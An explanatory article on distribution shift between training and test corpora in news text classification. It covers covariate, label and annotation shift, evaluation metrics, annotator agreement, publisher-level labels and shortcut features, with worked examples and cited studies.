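# Distribution shift between training and test corpora in news text classification, and the reliability of fine-grained labels

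## What can differ between two news corpora

News text classification assigns each news article a label from a fixed list, such as the newspaper desk it belongs to or the political side it leans towards. Researchers train a classifier on one corpus, or collection of articles, that is already labelled, then run it on another that is not. The two corpora rarely match. They may come from different outlets or years, cover different subjects, contain the labels in different proportions, or define the labels differently. These differences are together called distribution shift.

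The classifier is often a fine-tuned encoder. An encoder is a neural network, such as BERT or RoBERTa, that turns a text into a list of numbers. It is first pretrained on a very large body of unlabelled text. To fine-tune it, a researcher adds a small output layer with one output per label and continues training on labelled articles. For each article, the resulting model outputs a probability for every label. In *FrenchNews-7*, Sobhy (2026) fine-tuned CamemBERT on 61,345 articles from 13 French outlets to sort news into seven editorial desks. CamemBERT had been pretrained on about 138 gigabytes of French text.

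### What a random split measures

The standard test is to shuffle the labelled articles, train the classifier on one portion and score it on the rest. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli et al., 2022) recounts that for decades NLP researchers commonly required only that the test data differ from the training data, which a random split was enough to ensure.

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift* (Michel, 2021) describes a task as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs and a probability distribution p over pairs (x, y). In news classification, x is the text of an article and y is its label. The aim of training is a low expected loss under p. Nobody can compute the expected loss over all possible articles, so training minimises the average loss on the training articles. The held-out articles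 are a fresh sample from the same p, and the model's average error on them approaches its true error under p as the sample grows.

If the new corpus follows a different distribution q, the argument no longer applies, and the test score could match the classifier's performance on the new corpus only by luck. A larger test set does not help, because it only makes the estimate of the error under p more precise. Sobhy's classifier reached an accuracy of 86.0% on a random split of 13,146 articles, with a 95% confidence interval of 85.4% to 86.6%. On four outlets absent from training, its accuracy was 79.9%, far below that interval.

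### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution of texts and labels factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) is the distribution of texts, and p(y|x) is the probability of a label given the text. In the other factorisation, p(y) is the share of each label, and p(x|y) is the distribution of texts with that label. Each kind of shift is a change in one of these factors.

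Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of texts changes but the probability of each label given the text does not: q(x) ≠ p(x), q(y|x) = p(y|x). This can still cause errors, because a classifier only approximates p(y|x), and does so best for kinds of text that were common in training. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) describes the case where a kind of input is scarce in training and common later, so that the classifier's probabilities are poor for much of the new data.

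**Label shift** changes p(y) and leaves p(x|y) alone: q(y) ≠ p(y), q(x|y) = p(x|y). By Bayes' rule the probability of a label given a text then moves too. With w(y) = q(y)/p(y),

q(y|x) = p(y|x) w(y) / Σₖ p(k|x) w(k)

where the sum runs over all labels k. Suppose economy articles make up 10% of the training corpus and 30% of the new one, and a classifier gives some article a 0.40 chance of being economy. The weights are 3 for economy and 0.7/0.9 for everything else, and the correct probability in the new corpus is 0.72. The article has gone from probably not economy to probably economy, and nobody has changed their mind about what economy means. Corrections for label shift apply this formula with an estimate of q(y).

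**Annotation shift** changes p(y|x) because the two corpora are labelled differently. In the pure case, p(x) stays the same. The term comes from *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019), which defines it as the same item tending to receive a different label in each setting and gives annotation policy and annotator experience as typical causes. According to the paper, correcting for it may require relabelling part of the data unless one can make assumptions about how the labelling changed. Label shift also changes p(y|x), but the change in label proportions fully determines how, whereas a new annotation rule can change p(y|x) in any way.

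The definitions of covariate shift and label shift can overlap. González and colleagues give the example of two classes whose texts never resemble each other. A change in the class proportions then alters p(x) but leaves p(y|x) and p(x|y) unchanged, so it counts as both covariate shift and label shift. To separate the two, they require p(x|y) to change under covariate shift. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, covariate shift and label shift cannot be distinguished from data alone. Distinguishing them also requires knowing, or guessing, how the corpus was produced.

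Terminology also varies between papers. Label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift and global drift, among other names. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in p(y|x), which is called annotation shift here and "concept shift" in Michel's thesis. Comparing formulas across papers is therefore safer than comparing names.

### One economy label, two newspapers

A classifier might be trained on a national daily in a capital city and then run on a regional paper from the coast, both of which have an economy desk.

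A daily's economy pages may cover interest rates and the stock exchange, while a coastal paper's cover fish prices and ferry companies. Editors at both papers would still put any given article in the same section. This is covariate shift, and a classifier that relies on words like "bonds" will fail to recognize an article about a fish auction as economy news.

If both papers instead buy their economy articles from the same agency, so that the texts are alike, but these make up one in five articles in the daily and one in twenty in the coastal paper, the difference is called label shift. The classifier recognises economy articles as well as before, but a larger share of the articles it labels as economy in the coastal paper belong to other categories.

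Finally, two corpora can differ in how they label the same text, which is called annotation shift. For example, the daily files an article about a shipyard strike under economy, while the coastal paper files the same article under society. The article's text is not enough to determine which paper's rule applies.

In practice, these differences occur together, and one can be mistaken for another. If the shipyard closes, the coastal paper prints many articles of a kind the classifier has hardly seen, and it files half of them under society. Its share of economy articles then looks low, and anyone who only counts labels would diagnose label shift, even though part of the cause is how the paper files its articles.

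Something similar seems to happen in Sobhy's data. Of 300 economy articles from the unseen outlets, the classifier assigned 64 to society and 37 to politics. A human annotator who saw only the headline and text agreed with the outlets' economy label on 22 of 40 articles, which points to editorial convention. But 40 articles is a small sample, and low agreement alone does not prove a shift, because the economy label may have been nearly as hard to guess at the original 13 outlets, where it was also the weakest label. The unseen-outlet test also introduces some label shift by design, because it has equal numbers of every label, while in the main corpus society accounts for 22% of articles and economy for 9%.

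### Where the differences come from in news

In *Yesterday's News*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) built a benchmark for detecting unreliable news that covers six sources of distribution shift: time, event, topic, publisher, political bias and type of misinformation. News corpora can also differ in country and labelling method.

A change of outlet can bring all three shifts at once, since outlets differ in style, in what they cover and in how they categorize it. It also removes any house-style cues the classifier used as a shortcut. Verhoeven and colleagues distinguish events, which have a definite and narrow time span, from topics, which are large groups of events that stay fairly stable. Changes in either mainly affect p(x), but a big enough event can also require a new label. *Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2026) gives COVID-19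 as the example. A classifier with a fixed list of labels must assign every article about a new subject to an existing label. Reweighting cannot fix this, because p(y) in the label shift formula is zero for the new label and w(y) therefore has no finite value.

The effect of publication date is hard to isolate because the outlets in a corpus also tend to change from year to year. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore test on other years using only publishers that the classifier saw in training. Political leaning matters when the training corpus lacks one side. To study this, they train without left-leaning or without right-leaning outlets and check how the classifier performs on the excluded side.

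The meaning of a label can change with the country. Sobhy's "international" label depends on geography rather than subject, so a report on a French election is domestic politics in France but would presumably be international news in Belgium. The labelling method can also change what a label means. Sobhy took 72% of the labels from the section name in the article's web address and had a language model supply the rest. Verhoeven and colleagues gave each article the rating of its outlet.

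### What makes a label fine-grained

Fine-grained labels divide a coarse category into several similar ones. Some correspond to editorial desks, and Sobhy uses seven of these: society, culture and leisure, international, domestic politics, sport, economy, and science and technology. Others split "unreliable" news into types. The ratings that Verhoeven and colleagues use distinguish satire, conspiracy and pseudoscience, and "questionable sources", whose articles, they say, are meant to mimic reliable outlets. Ideology labels place an outlet or article on the left, in the centre or on the right. Frame labels record the angle from which an article presents an issue. Immigration, for example, may be presented as a matter of jobs, crime or compassion. Labels for propaganda techniques, such as loaded language or appeals to fear, usually apply to a passage, and one article can contain several techniques.

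Close labels share vocabulary, and a small change in labelling convention can move many articles from one to another. If economy and society are merged into "domestic news", confusing the two no longer counts as an error. But coarse labels also have a disadvantage, which González and colleagues illustrate with an example from marine biology, where researchers group plankton species into broad classes. When one species multiplies, the make-up of its class changes. If the researchers had labelled each species, they would have seen only label shift, for which corrections exist. Similarly, a recession that doubles the reporting on layoffs changes the make-up of "economy". Finer labels would make this change easier to handle, provided that annotators could apply them consistently.

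### Scores for one label and for all of them

A confusion matrix counts how often each true label receives each predicted label. Here is an invented one for 400 articles.

| True label | Predicted economy | Predicted politics | Predicted society | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 50 | 20 | 30 | 100 |
| Politics | 5 | 85 | 10 | 100 |
| Society | 5 | 15 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 60 | 120 | 220 | 400 |

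**Precision** is the share of the classifier's predictions of a label that are correct. For economy it is 50/60, or 0.83. **Recall** is the share of articles with the label that the classifier finds, here 50/100, or 0.50. **F1** is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. It is 0.625 for economy, 0.77 for politics and 0.86 for society. **Macro-F1** is the plain average of the three F1 scores, 0.752, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. **Accuracy** is the share of all articles labelled correctly, 315/400, or 0.79. The economy scores are close to those Sobhy measured for that desk on the unseen outlets, which were a precision of 0.81, a recall of 0.52 and an F1 of 0.63.

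The **Matthews correlation coefficient** (MCC) uses all four cells of a yes-or-no table. For economy against the rest there are 50 true positives (TP), 10 false positives (FP), 50 false negatives (FN) and 290 true negatives (TN):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) = 0.57

**Average precision** needs no cut-off between yes and no. It is calculated by ranking the articles by the classifier's score for one label, taking the precision at each rank where a true example appears, and averaging those values. If an outlet has two satirical articles and they are ranked 1 and 3, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83.

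Under pure label shift, suppose the new corpus has 20 economy articles instead of 100. The classifier treats each kind of article as before, so the economy row of the matrix becomes 10, 4 and 6. Recall for economy is still 0.50, because it depends only on p(x|y), but precision falls from 0.83 to 0.50. Accuracy rises to 0.86, and macro-F1 falls only from 0.752 to 0.747. Someone who looked only at these overall scores would miss that half the articles now marked as economy belong to other classes.

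Verhoeven and colleagues report MCC beside F1 because F1 depends heavily on label proportions and MCC is more robust to them. But *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) lists MCC with accuracy and F1 among the scores that change when proportions do. In the example, F1 for economy drops from 0.625 to 0.50 and MCC from 0.57 to 0.47, so MCC is only slightly more robust there.

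### Shifts that researchers assume without checking

A test on shifted data is informative only if someone knows what shifted. Hupkes and colleagues examined 619 generalisation experiments in 449 papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research. They classified each experiment by its motivation, the type of generalisation it tests, the type of shift, the source of the shift, and the stage of training or testing where the shift occurs. Most experiments concerned covariate shift. Relatively many involved what they call "assumed shift", in which researchers claimed to test generalisation but never examined how the test data related to the training data. The share of such experiments had grown in the preceding years. Hupkes and colleagues suspect this is because researchers increasingly use huge, often private pretraining corpora that nobody can compare with a test set.

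Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge that a change of domain may also change the labels, but they count it as covariate shift unless a paper specifies otherwise. This assumes that the labels stay the same, which is questionable for news because outlets differ widely over which stories belong in the economy section.

*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (2024) repeats the concern about private training data, this time for large language models, and warns that researchers may overestimate how well these models generalise. The same risk applies to smaller encoders. Verhoeven and colleagues used one whose pretraining data included news articles from September 2016 to February 2019, and their benchmark covers 2017 to 2022. The encoder may therefore have been pretrained on some of the "unseen" articles, though without their labels.

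A model's performance under one shift may not predict its performance under another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tracked their scores on seven shifted test sets during training. They then correlated the scores across test sets, controlling for performance on the original data. Scores on the same two test sets could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another. One model scored 86.0% on one shifted set and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. They could not determine whether the models had seen the test sets in pretraining, and they studied no news and used at most 128 training examples per run. If the pattern holds for news, a good score on unseen outlets is weak evidence about performance on unseen years.

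## Checking whether the labels mean the same thing in both corpora

Annotation shift is the first kind of distribution shift to rule out. If two corpora follow different labelling rules, a classifier that has learned the training rules perfectly will still make errors on the new corpus, and its developers will look for the fault in the model. The check is also easy to start, because the first step is reading and requires no trained classifier.

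### Reading two codebooks side by side

A codebook defines the labels and tells annotators how to decide borderline cases. A newspaper may have no codebook for its desks, in which case the section names and a few dozen articles per section have to serve instead. For each training label, the builder of the classifier writes down the nearest label in the new corpus and how the two relate: same scope, broader, narrower, overlapping, or no counterpart. Borderline cases deserve more attention than definitions, because two newspapers can both define economy as business, finance and markets and still send a shipyard strike to different desks.

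Sobhy made such a table, called a crosswalk, to match the seven French desks with the 17 top-level subjects of Media Topics, a standard from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC). Ten of the 17 subjects correspond to a desk, and four of those (society, crime and justice, education, health) correspond to the society desk. The other seven, including environment, labour, weather, and "conflict, war and peace", have no corresponding desk. The "international" desk matches no IPTC subject because it is defined by geography.

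To measure the effect of the mismatch, Sobhy ran EMMediaTopic, a classifier trained on 21,000 non-French articles with IPTC labels, on the French test articles. "Conflict, war and peace" was its third most frequent prediction, at 9.3% of articles. French newsrooms file such stories under international or politics, so this label can fit an article's subject and still not match a single desk. Sobhy translated the other predictions through the crosswalk and left the international desk out of the scoring. Macro-F1 over the remaining six desks was 0.722 when untranslatable predictions counted as errors, and 0.781 when Sobhy scored only the articles with a translatable prediction.

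Sobhy gives two incompatible explanations for the shortfall against the French classifier, blaming mostly the change of language and domain in one place and the mismatched taxonomy in another. The French classifier averages about 0.84 on the same six desks, so excluding the untranslatable predictions closes roughly half the gap, though this estimate is approximate because the excluded articles may have been harder. The exclusion raised the society score most, from 0.591 to 0.736, while politics rose only from 0.771 to 0.796. The war category is the most visible mismatch, but it probably did not lower the scores most, since many war stories presumably belonged to the international desk. Subjects such as environment and disasters may have had a larger effect, by lowering the society score.

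### Relabelling a sample under both rules

A crosswalk lists the differences between the two labeling rules but not how often they change an article's label. To measure that, the builder draws a sample from each corpus and has annotators label every article under both rules, with at least two people working independently under each rule. Two people applying the same rule will sometimes disagree, and how often they do measures how much room the rule leaves for interpretation. Labels assigned under different rules will disagree for that reason and also because the rules differ, so only disagreement beyond the same-rule rate is evidence of annotation shift. If two people using the daily's rule agree on 85% of articles, and labels assigned under the daily's rule match those assigned under the coastal paper's rule on 84%, the rules hardly differ in practice.

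The articles must come from both corpora, because the two labeling rules may agree on stock-market reports but differ on strikes, which only the coastal paper covers often. Annotators should also not know which outlet an article comes from. In BASIL, a corpus of American political news, annotators compared three outlets' articles about the same event with the outlets' identities hidden (*In Plain Sight*, 2019).

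Raw agreement is hard to interpret because people agree by chance too. **Cohen's kappa** (κ) corrects for this with two annotators:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share expected if each annotator kept their own label proportions but assigned the labels at random. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In Sobhy's check of 270 articles from unseen outlets, a blinded annotator's label matched the outlet's desk for 82.6% of the articles. With seven labels in nearly equal numbers, pₑ is about 1/7, so κ = (0.826 − 0.143)/0.857 = 0.80.

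That is a good result overall, but the annotator agreed with the label on only 22 of the 40 economy articles in the sample, compared with about 87% of the other 230. Agreement should therefore be reported for each label, with enough articles to estimate it precisely. For 22 out of 40, the 95% interval runs from 40% to 69%. With 100 articles and the same agreement, it would still run from about 45% to 64%.

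Kappa also depends on label proportions. Suppose two annotators marking satire agree on 90 of 100 articles. If each marks half the articles as satire, kappa is 0.80. If each marks only 8, chance agreement is 85% and kappa falls to 0.32. So a lower kappa on a new corpus may only mean that the label is rarer there.

**Krippendorff's alpha** is α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if labels were drawn at random from the pooled labels of all annotators. It allows for more than two annotators, missing labels, and scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. With two annotators and unordered labels, it is usually close to kappa. In the second satire example, it is also 0.32.

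### How human disagreement limits a score

A classifier that always gives the correct label will score 85% if only 85% of the labels used to grade it are correct. A classifier can score higher only by reproducing some of the annotators' mistakes. Training on their labels encourages this, but reproducing those mistakes may not raise the score on a corpus that other people labelled.

Nobody knows the annotators' true accuracy, but *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) derives an upper bound from their agreement. For K annotators, with ℓᵢ the label from annotator i, average accuracy is at most

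√( (1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ P(ℓᵢ = ℓⱼ) )

provided that annotators are no less likely to be right on articles that a colleague got right. The double sum includes each annotator's agreement with themselves, which is always 1. For two annotators who agree on 70% of articles, the bound is √((1 + 1 + 0.7 + 0.7)/4) = 0.92. The self-agreement terms make it generous when annotators are few. With many annotators at the same level of agreement, it approaches √0.7, or 0.84.

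Using the same annotations to set a ceiling and to grade the classifier is circular. For emotion labels, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this by splitting each text's annotators into two groups, one to estimate the ceiling and one to score the classifier. A score clearly above the ceiling is then a warning that the ceiling estimate may be too low, test annotations may have leaked into training, or the two calculations may not match. The method needs several annotators per text, but a builder with only two can still treat a score above human agreement as a reason to look for a mistake.

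### Labels for claims, articles and publishers

Two corpora can use the same word for a label and still have attached it to different things.

| What receives the judgement | How an article gets its label | A typical wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| A claim | A fact-checker judges one statement, and articles containing it take the verdict | An article that quotes a false claim in order to refute it |
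| An article | Someone reads the article and judges it | A borderline article on which readers disagree |
| A publisher | A rating organisation judges the outlet, and every article copies the rating | A sober report from a partisan outlet |

Publisher-level labels are popular because they cost almost nothing per article. *DpgMedia2019* (Yeh, Loni and colleagues, 2019) contains more than 100,000 Dutch articles with publisher-level partisanship labels, and 776 that readers judged individually.

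Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, collected 34,737 articles from AllSides, an American site that rates news as left, center or right. Only 1,080 of them, or 3.11%, had a label that differed from their outlet's. Copying the outlet's label would therefore be right for 96.9% of these articles without any use of their text, which means a classifier could also do very well just by learning to recognise outlets. The 3.11% may be an underestimate, because AllSides selects articles to represent the sides of a debate, which could favour pieces typical of their outlets.

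In BASIL, by contrast, annotators judged a large number of articles from each of Fox News, the *New York Times* and *HuffPost* to be centrist, according to *Context in Informational Bias Detection* (2020). The two findings are not strictly comparable, because BASIL's annotators ranked three articles against one another, while "center" on AllSides is a political position of its own. In *Empirical Evaluation of Three Common Assumptions in Building Political Media Bias Datasets*, Ganguly, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2020) used articles they had labelled by hand to test common assumptions, including that an outlet's leaning is stable across topics. They warn that these assumptions can fail even in a small dataset.

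The largest public test of publisher-level labels was *SemEval-2019 Task 4* (Kiesel, Mestre and colleagues, 2019), a competition to detect hyperpartisan news, meaning articles with an extreme left-wing or right-wing standpoint. The organisers supplied 754,000 articles from 383 publishers, each given its publisher's label, and 1,273 articles each rated by three people on a five-point scale. They kept 628 of the hand-labelled articles for the test and let no publisher appear in both the training and test sets.

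The winning team reached an accuracy of 82.2% after training on only the 645 public hand-labelled articles. It had tried to include the publisher-labelled set but found no way to improve its results with it. The second-placed team also trained only on the hand-labelled articles, and the third used the publisher-labelled set only to select telling phrases. Of the five teams that Kiesel and colleagues name as training only on publisher labels, the best reached 72.9%. One team did improve its accuracy by pretraining word representations on the text of the publisher-labelled set, without using its labels.

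Kiesel and colleagues suspect that copying a publisher's label to its articles mislabels the most informative ones, such as moderate pieces from hyperpartisan publishers. A classifier would learn from those articles to separate partisanship from house style. They also scored 30 systems on a second test set of 4,000 publisher-labelled articles, and the rankings changed a great deal. The system that won on the hand-labelled articles came eighth on the second set, where the winner was a system that had previously come 27th. The hand labels were also far from perfect, with an alpha of 0.5 even after the organisers removed articles with low agreement.

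Later researchers handled the publisher-labelled set in different ways. *Embedding-Based Approaches to Hyperpartisan News Detection* (2025) excludes it as too noisy. *Text and author-level political inference using heterogeneous knowledge representations* (2022) keeps it for a separate task, predicting the leaning of the source. The second choice seems to reflect the labels better, since they are suitable for classifying publishers.

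Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026) report a more favourable result for publisher labels in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, from the student research workshop of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They trained BERT on each of three fake-news datasets with article-level labels, then tested it on all three. They repeated this with training articles from NELA-GT-2019, a large publisher-labelled corpus, added in one of two ways. In the first, they used the publisher's rating as each article's label. In the second, they discarded the ratings and used only the text, through virtual adversarial training, which penalises a classifier when a slight change to its input changes its prediction.

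Adding the publisher labels raised F1 by an average of 27.0 points on the other datasets and lowered it by 0.7 points on the training dataset's own test set. Adding the same corpus as unlabelled text raised F1 by 0.7 points on that test set and lowered it by 1.4 points on the other datasets, based on an average of the published scores.

This result differs from the competition's because the competing teams had article-level labels made under the same rule as the test labels, and Kishi and colleagues' cross-dataset classifiers did not. Training on publisher labels worked less well than training on article labels that followed the test's rule, but better than training on article labels that followed a different one. BERT trained on the publisher-labelled corpus alone averaged 0.74 on the three datasets, about the same as the cross-dataset average when article labels from another dataset were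 added.

Some of the gain may also come from the test sets. One of them, ISOT, takes all its real news from Reuters and its fake news from other outlets, so its labels follow the source even though they are nominally assigned to individual articles. A classifier that has learned to tell publishers apart could therefore do well on it.

A shared labelling rule did not guarantee transfer either. BERT trained on the 2019 edition of the publisher-labelled corpus scored 0.787 on held-out articles from that year and 0.613 on the 2020 edition, which uses the same labelling rule. The 2020 edition has about twice as many sources, and 52% of its articles are fake, compared with 22% in the 2019 edition.

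### American frames on Brazilian news

Frame labels are a harder case than desks because annotators have to judge an article's angle. *Generalizability of Media Frames* (Daffara, Dattawad and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the labels of the Media Frames Corpus (14 frames and a catch-all "other") work outside the American policy debates they were devised for. Two annotators, one Brazilian and one Portuguese, applied them to 300 political and economic articles from the Brazilian news site G1, creating the FrameNews-PT corpus.

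Daffara and colleagues distinguish agreement, meaning that annotators choose the same frame for the same article, from completeness, meaning that every article has a suitable frame. Agreement on the main frame was high, with an alpha of 0.78, while alpha in the American corpus never exceeded 0.70. This is partly due to the procedure, in which the same two people discussed difficult cases after each of four rounds and often fell back on general frames.

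That habit suggests that the label set is incomplete for Brazilian news. The annotators never used "cultural identity", used six other frames fewer than 20 times each, and put Brazilian issues that fitted no specific frame under broad ones such as "economic". The problem did not show up in the share of articles labelled "other", which was about 13%, much as in the American corpus. Annotators can therefore agree closely even when the labels no longer describe the news very well.

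Annotators' familiarity with the country also affected their labels. In an article about an increase in *bolsas*, the Brazilian annotator recognised scholarships and chose the policy frame, while the Portuguese annotator thought of the stock exchange (*bolsa de valores*) and chose the economic frame.

Daffara and colleagues then fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, on 21,751 American examples. Its accuracy was 67% on held-out American articles and 53% on the Brazilian ones. The Brazilian figure is generous, because a prediction counted as correct if it matched either annotator. F1, calculated for each Brazilian annotator separately and then averaged, fell further, from 0.68 to 0.48. Language, topics and frame proportions all changed at once, so the fall does not measure annotation shift alone. It may even understate how poorly the model transferred, because GPT-4o, working only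 from written instructions, improved from 46% on the American test set to 59% on the Brazilian one, which suggests that the Brazilian set was easier to score well on.

The classifier did worst on five frames: quality of life, capacity and resources, fairness and equality, morality, and policy prescription and evaluation. The annotators also agreed least on the first three. At least one of the five weaknesses was hard to foresee from the American results. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron, 2025) lists capacity and resources among the frames this classifier predicted well on the American test, with an F1 of 0.70. Three of the five frames have fewer than 20 Brazilian articles each, so their exact scores are uncertain.

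Vague definitions seem to make labelling harder for both people and models. Daffara and colleagues modelled GPT-4o's accuracy on each American frame, and the only significant predictor was how well the American annotators had agreed on that frame. The evidence is modest because there are only 15 labels, but GPT-4o had not been trained on those annotators' labels, so it was not simply copying their inconsistencies.

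### Low agreement and high scores

Higher agreement does not always mean that a classifier will learn a label set better. Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas*, compared two schemas for labelling propaganda in tweets about Russia's war in Ukraine, which are shorter and noisier than news articles. Their own schema groups messages by intent, such as shifting blame or manufacturing consent. The other names rhetorical techniques. Cohen's kappa was 0.309 for the intent schema and 0.594 for the technique schema.

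After fine-tuning, three of the four language models did better on the technique schema, but the best model had a higher weighted F1, an average in which common labels count for more, on the intent schema (0.685 against 0.661). The order reverses for the best macro-F1 scores, which were 0.539 on the intent schema and 0.560 on the technique schema. The kappas refer to 17 detailed propaganda labels and the F1 scores to six broad categories, so they do not describe the same task. The propaganda tweets also differ between the two schemas, and each test set has only 200 tweets, so a difference of two points is not a good basis for choosing between label sets. The gap in kappa is more informative because kappa reflects how often a second annotator would have chosen different labels.

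### Merge, map, relabel or drop

Several labels can be mapped to one when the new corpus has coarser labels. For example, predictions of "crime", "education" and "health" can all become "society". Splitting "society" back into those three requires reading the articles again, because the label doesn't distinguish between them. A mapping also has to hold for every article under the fine label. Mapping all of "health" to "society" will mislabel a report on a new drug if the new corpus files it under "science".

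Where labels overlap in both directions, the builder can merge them in both corpora. Combining economy and society removes the disagreement over how to label the strike, but economic coverage can then no longer be measured separately. Merging can improve agreement considerably. Stähelin and colleagues grouped the technique labels into six categories and obtained an alpha of 0.78, compared with 0.594 for the detailed labels, though their annotators could see the earlier detailed annotations, which probably helped.

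Dropping a label is simplest when few outlets use it. Sobhy kept only desks that at least 10 of the 13 outlets had and that held at least 3.5% of articles, which excluded environment (2.2%) and health (1.2%). Articles about pollution and hospitals still appear, however, and here most of them end up under society. Leaving such articles out of the evaluation inflates the classifier's score, as in the IPTC test, where the score rose without any change to the model. Anyone who drops articles should report how many.

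Relabelling keeps the fine distinctions and the labels' meaning in the new corpus, but it takes time and money. Each annotator of the 300 Brazilian articles worked 27 hours and received 445 euros, which is a little over five minutes and about 1.50 euros per article. At that rate, relabelling 200 articles from each corpus under both rules, with two annotators per rule, would take 144 hours and cost about 2,400 euros, though desk labels should be quicker to assign than frames.

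If only the totals for each label matter, a sample labelled under both rules can be used to convert them from one rule to the other. Suppose 70% of the articles that count as economy under the daily's rule also count as economy under the coastal paper's, and 5% of all other articles become economy. A corpus with 20% economy articles under the first rule then has 0.7 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 18% under the second. These rates depend on the mix of stories, so they should be estimated from the corpus being converted. They do not identify which articles changed label.

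### Why more unlabelled text does not help

Unlabelled articles from the new corpus cost almost nothing to collect, but even a large number of them cannot show which labelling rule was used. They only provide information about q(x), the distribution of texts, and annotation shift is a change in q(y|x), the distribution of labels given a text.

Imagine two coastal papers that print exactly the same articles. One files strikes under economy and the other under society. A training method that receives the daily's labelled articles and a coastal paper's unlabelled ones gets the same input in both cases, so it produces the same classifier. For each strike story, the classifier's answer can match at most one of the papers. If D is the set of texts that the two papers label differently, then

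error at paper 1 + error at paper 2 ≥ q(D)

The error at one of the newspapers must therefore be at least half of q(D), however many unlabelled articles the method uses. Suppose strikes make up 4% of articles and other economy stories another 4%, and the classifier labels all of these as economy and everything else correctly. At the newspaper that files strikes under society, its accuracy is still 96%, but half of its economy predictions are wrong.

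Unlabelled text can help with label shift because the builder assumes that texts within each label stay alike from one corpus to the other, which ties the texts to the labels. Other methods assume that similar texts share a label. One of these, virtual adversarial training, extends whatever rule the training labels contain. Kishi and colleagues found a small average loss across datasets, which fits this account but does not test it directly, because their unlabelled text did not come from the datasets they tested on.

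A few labelled articles can distinguish the two coastal papers where unlabelled articles cannot. If both papers are consistent, one strike story with its section name is enough. If a paper files strikes sometimes under economy and sometimes under society, and nothing in the text explains the choice, a larger labelled sample will show the proportions, which a classifier can at best report as probabilities.

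## Looking for shortcuts in the training corpus

A classifier can fail on a new corpus that follows the same labelling rule as its training corpus because it learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training corpus but has no stable link to it elsewhere. An outlet's house style is one example. A random split hides shortcuts, since they work as well on the test articles as on the training articles. Several experiments that take little effort, called probes, can reveal shortcuts before the builder has seen any articles from the new corpus.

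### How a corpus teaches a shortcut

Suppose a corpus takes all its economy articles from a financial daily and all its society articles from a tabloid. A classifier could label every training article correctly either by learning what the articles are about or by learning to tell the two papers apart by their bylines, photo credits and sentence length. Training would not favor the first method, even though only that method would work on articles from a third newspaper.

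Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, describes each article as a pair (s, c), where s is the publisher's style and formatting and c is the content that bears on the label y. The problem arises when

I(s; y) in training ≫ I(s; y) in use

Here I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing s does not help to predict y. Collecting more articles in the same way or using a larger model does not help, because the corpus lacks the articles that would distinguish the two rules, namely society stories from the financial daily and economy stories from the tabloid. Verma argues that the model then learns whichever rule is easier to extract, which is usually style. This can also happen when both outlets cover both topics. If nine in ten economy articles come from the financial daily, recognising the paper is still an easy way to get most labels right.

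Verma's example is ISOT, the corpus whose real news all comes from Reuters. It circulates on Kaggle as "Fake and Real News" and contains 21,417 real articles and 23,481 fake ones from sites that fact-checkers had flagged. Published classifiers routinely score above 0.98 on it. Verma kept the classifiers simple and varied the data, and the whole study of linear models took about twelve minutes on one processor. The labels are only "real" and "fake", but the same probes work for desk or frame labels.

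### Metadata without the text

The first probe is a classifier trained only on an article's metadata, such as its section, author, date and web address. On ISOT, the subject field alone gave an F1 of 1.000. Real articles have the subject "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and fake ones have six other subjects, including "left-news" and "Middle-east". A table of subjects against labels would have shown this without training a classifier. *FakeSwarm* (2023) lists the subjects of both classes and concludes that they do not help to distinguish real from fake, although the two lists have no subject in common.

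When the corpus records the outlet, the builder can give each article its outlet's most common label and count how often that is right. This calculation gave 96.9% for the AllSides articles. If the result is no better than always guessing the corpus's most common label, recognising the outlet offers little advantage. In *Fake News Theories* (2026), a source-credibility score accounted for 97.2% of feature importance on GossipCop, a collection of celebrity news.

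The same score had negligible importance on the Kaggle corpus, which has no reliable publisher field. A classifier trained on that corpus could still use the shortcut, because the text itself can reveal the publisher.

### A bag of words and its strongest words

A bag-of-words classifier ignores word order and gives each word one weight. With logistic regression, the probability that an article is fake is

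P(fake | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where w holds the weights, b is a constant, and x has one entry per word. Verma also included pairs of adjacent words. Each entry is proportional to

(1 + ln tf) × (ln((1 + N)/(1 + df)) + 1)

where tf is the number of times the word occurs in the article and df is the number of the N training articles that contain it. Words that are frequent in this article and rare elsewhere count most. The builder can sort the weights and read which words decide the label.

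On ISOT, the strongest evidence for "real" included "said", the names of weekdays and "factbox". For "fake" it included "video", "featured image" and "getty images". These terms reflect the habits of a news agency and of web publishers, not whether a story is true.

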